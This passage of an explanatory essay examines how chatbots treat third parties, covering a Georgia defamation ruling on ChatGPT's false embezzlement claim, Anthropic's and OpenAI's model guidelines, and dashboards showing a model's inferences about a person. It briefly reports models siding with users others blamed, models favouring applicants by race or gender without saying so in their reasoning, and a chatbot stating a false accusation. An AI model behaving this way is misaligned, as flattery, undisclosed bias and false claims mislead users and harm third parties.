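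A Georgia court decided a similar case in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist about errors, the journalist hadn't believed the claim, and Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered damage. The result could differ where readers believe the claim and act on it, as Wolf River says its customers did.

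All three disputes concern specific factual claims, but much of what a chatbot might say about Ana is interpretation, such as that she is controlling or that her silence was meant to punish. Defamation law generally deals with false statements of fact, so it gives Ana little protection from an uncharitable interpretation, even if it ends her relationship with her sister.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

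Developers can set stricter standards than the law does. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, distinguishes the principals Claude acts for, such as users, from everyone else, including Ana. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should still care about the wellbeing of people who aren't its principals. In a negotiation, for instance, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. The constitution also lists privacy among the values Claude should weigh, and includes not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf in its standards of good professional conduct.

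OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, has more specific rules about personal information. The versions published in 2025 tell the assistant not to give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. For example, the assistant may give out a public official's office phone number but not their private one. It may usually work with personal information the user supplies, such as an email, as long as this doesn't help somebody cause harm.

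The two approaches often lead to the same result. Both allow the user to paste in Ana's message and ask how to answer it. Both would give the assistant reason to refuse if the user wanted to find out where Ana had moved after she cut off contact. But OpenAI states a rule about a type of information, while Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgement of everyone's interests. A rule is easier to test, but judgement may work better when a request contains no private information but would still be unfair to Ana, such as a request for a letter that misrepresents what she said.

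Neither document is evidence of how models behave. The GPT-4 results predate both, and the workplace and memory tests measure leaks in general, not compliance with either company's rules. Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that models from several developers often sided with users whom other people blamed, but that study also predates Anthropic's new constitution. A fair test of compliance would check whether a current model follows a single provision, such as consideration for the other side in a negotiation, when the user pushes the model not to.

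### Should users see what the model has inferred about Ana?

TalkTuner showed users what a model had inferred about them. In principle, a similar dashboard could show readings for Ana, such as "angry", "dishonest" or "depressed".

The best argument for a panel showing what the model has inferred about people is that unfounded inferences are otherwise hard to notice. If the model has encoded Ana as dishonest because she forgot to return a call, its advice about her may be slightly colder without using the word. A panel would let the user see this and object that nothing they wrote supports it. Written explanations can't be relied on to reveal such inferences, since models that favoured some job applicants by race or gender didn't mention doing so in their reasoning.

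But a dashboard works best when it describes the user, who can recognize and correct a wrong age or gender. She can't check Ana's mood or motives this way, and would probably "correct" them to match her side of the quarrel. The readings may also be unreliable, because probes that do well on generated text often fail on natural conversations. A score of 0.8 for "dishonest" could look like an independent finding when it only reflects what the user implied.

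The panel would also create a new flow of information in Nissenbaum's sense. A model's guess that Ana is depressed is a pattern among thousands of numbers until somebody decodes it. The panel would turn it into a readable statement about her health, which the user could photograph, forward or bring up in an argument. Ana didn't consent to the guess, can't see it and can't dispute it. Having the company do the monitoring instead of the user would avoid some of these dangers. But if the company monitored real conversations and kept logs, it would hold psychological profiles of people who may never have used its product.

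Developers can get most of the benefit without involving real people. They can look for unfounded inferences in conversations about invented sisters, where they know what the text supports and nobody's privacy is at stake. If they find that a model tends to treat missed calls as a sign of dishonesty, they can retrain it before it gives advice about real people. In real conversations, an assistant could separate the user's report from its own guesses, as Yuan and colleagues suggest, without giving Ana a score or saving the result. This would still reveal some inferences about Ana, but only those the reply relies on, and it would show the evidence beside them.
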